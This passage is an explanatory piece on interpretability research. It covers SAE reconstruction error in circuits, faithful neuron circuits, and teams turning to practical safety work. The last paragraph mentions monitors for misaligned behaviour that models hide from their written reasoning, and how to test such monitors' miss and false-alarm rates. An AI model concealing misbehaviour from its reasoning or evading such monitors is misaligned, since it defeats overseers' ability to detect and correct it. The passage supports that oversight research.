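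Circuits made of SAE latents also omit whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best available SAEs at a single layer usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth as much computing power. A circuit that spans several layers needs several SAEs, so it could lose even more. Newer SAEs may be better, but anyone who claims a full explanation should report how much of the original model's performance the circuit preserves.

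Circuits made of neurons avoid this reconstruction error, and inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing that such circuits can be both sparse and faithful. But a circuit can reproduce a model's usual behaviour while its on/off description leaves out something important, such as why the bracket circuit fails on long lists. A demanding test of an explanation is to predict from it where the model will fail and check those cases.

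Most safety applications don't require a full explanation of a model's computation, and leading research teams now put less emphasis on finding one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team now works on monitoring misaligned behaviour that models don't reveal in their written reasoning. To test a safety claim about such a monitor, researchers need to measure how often it misses this behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm.
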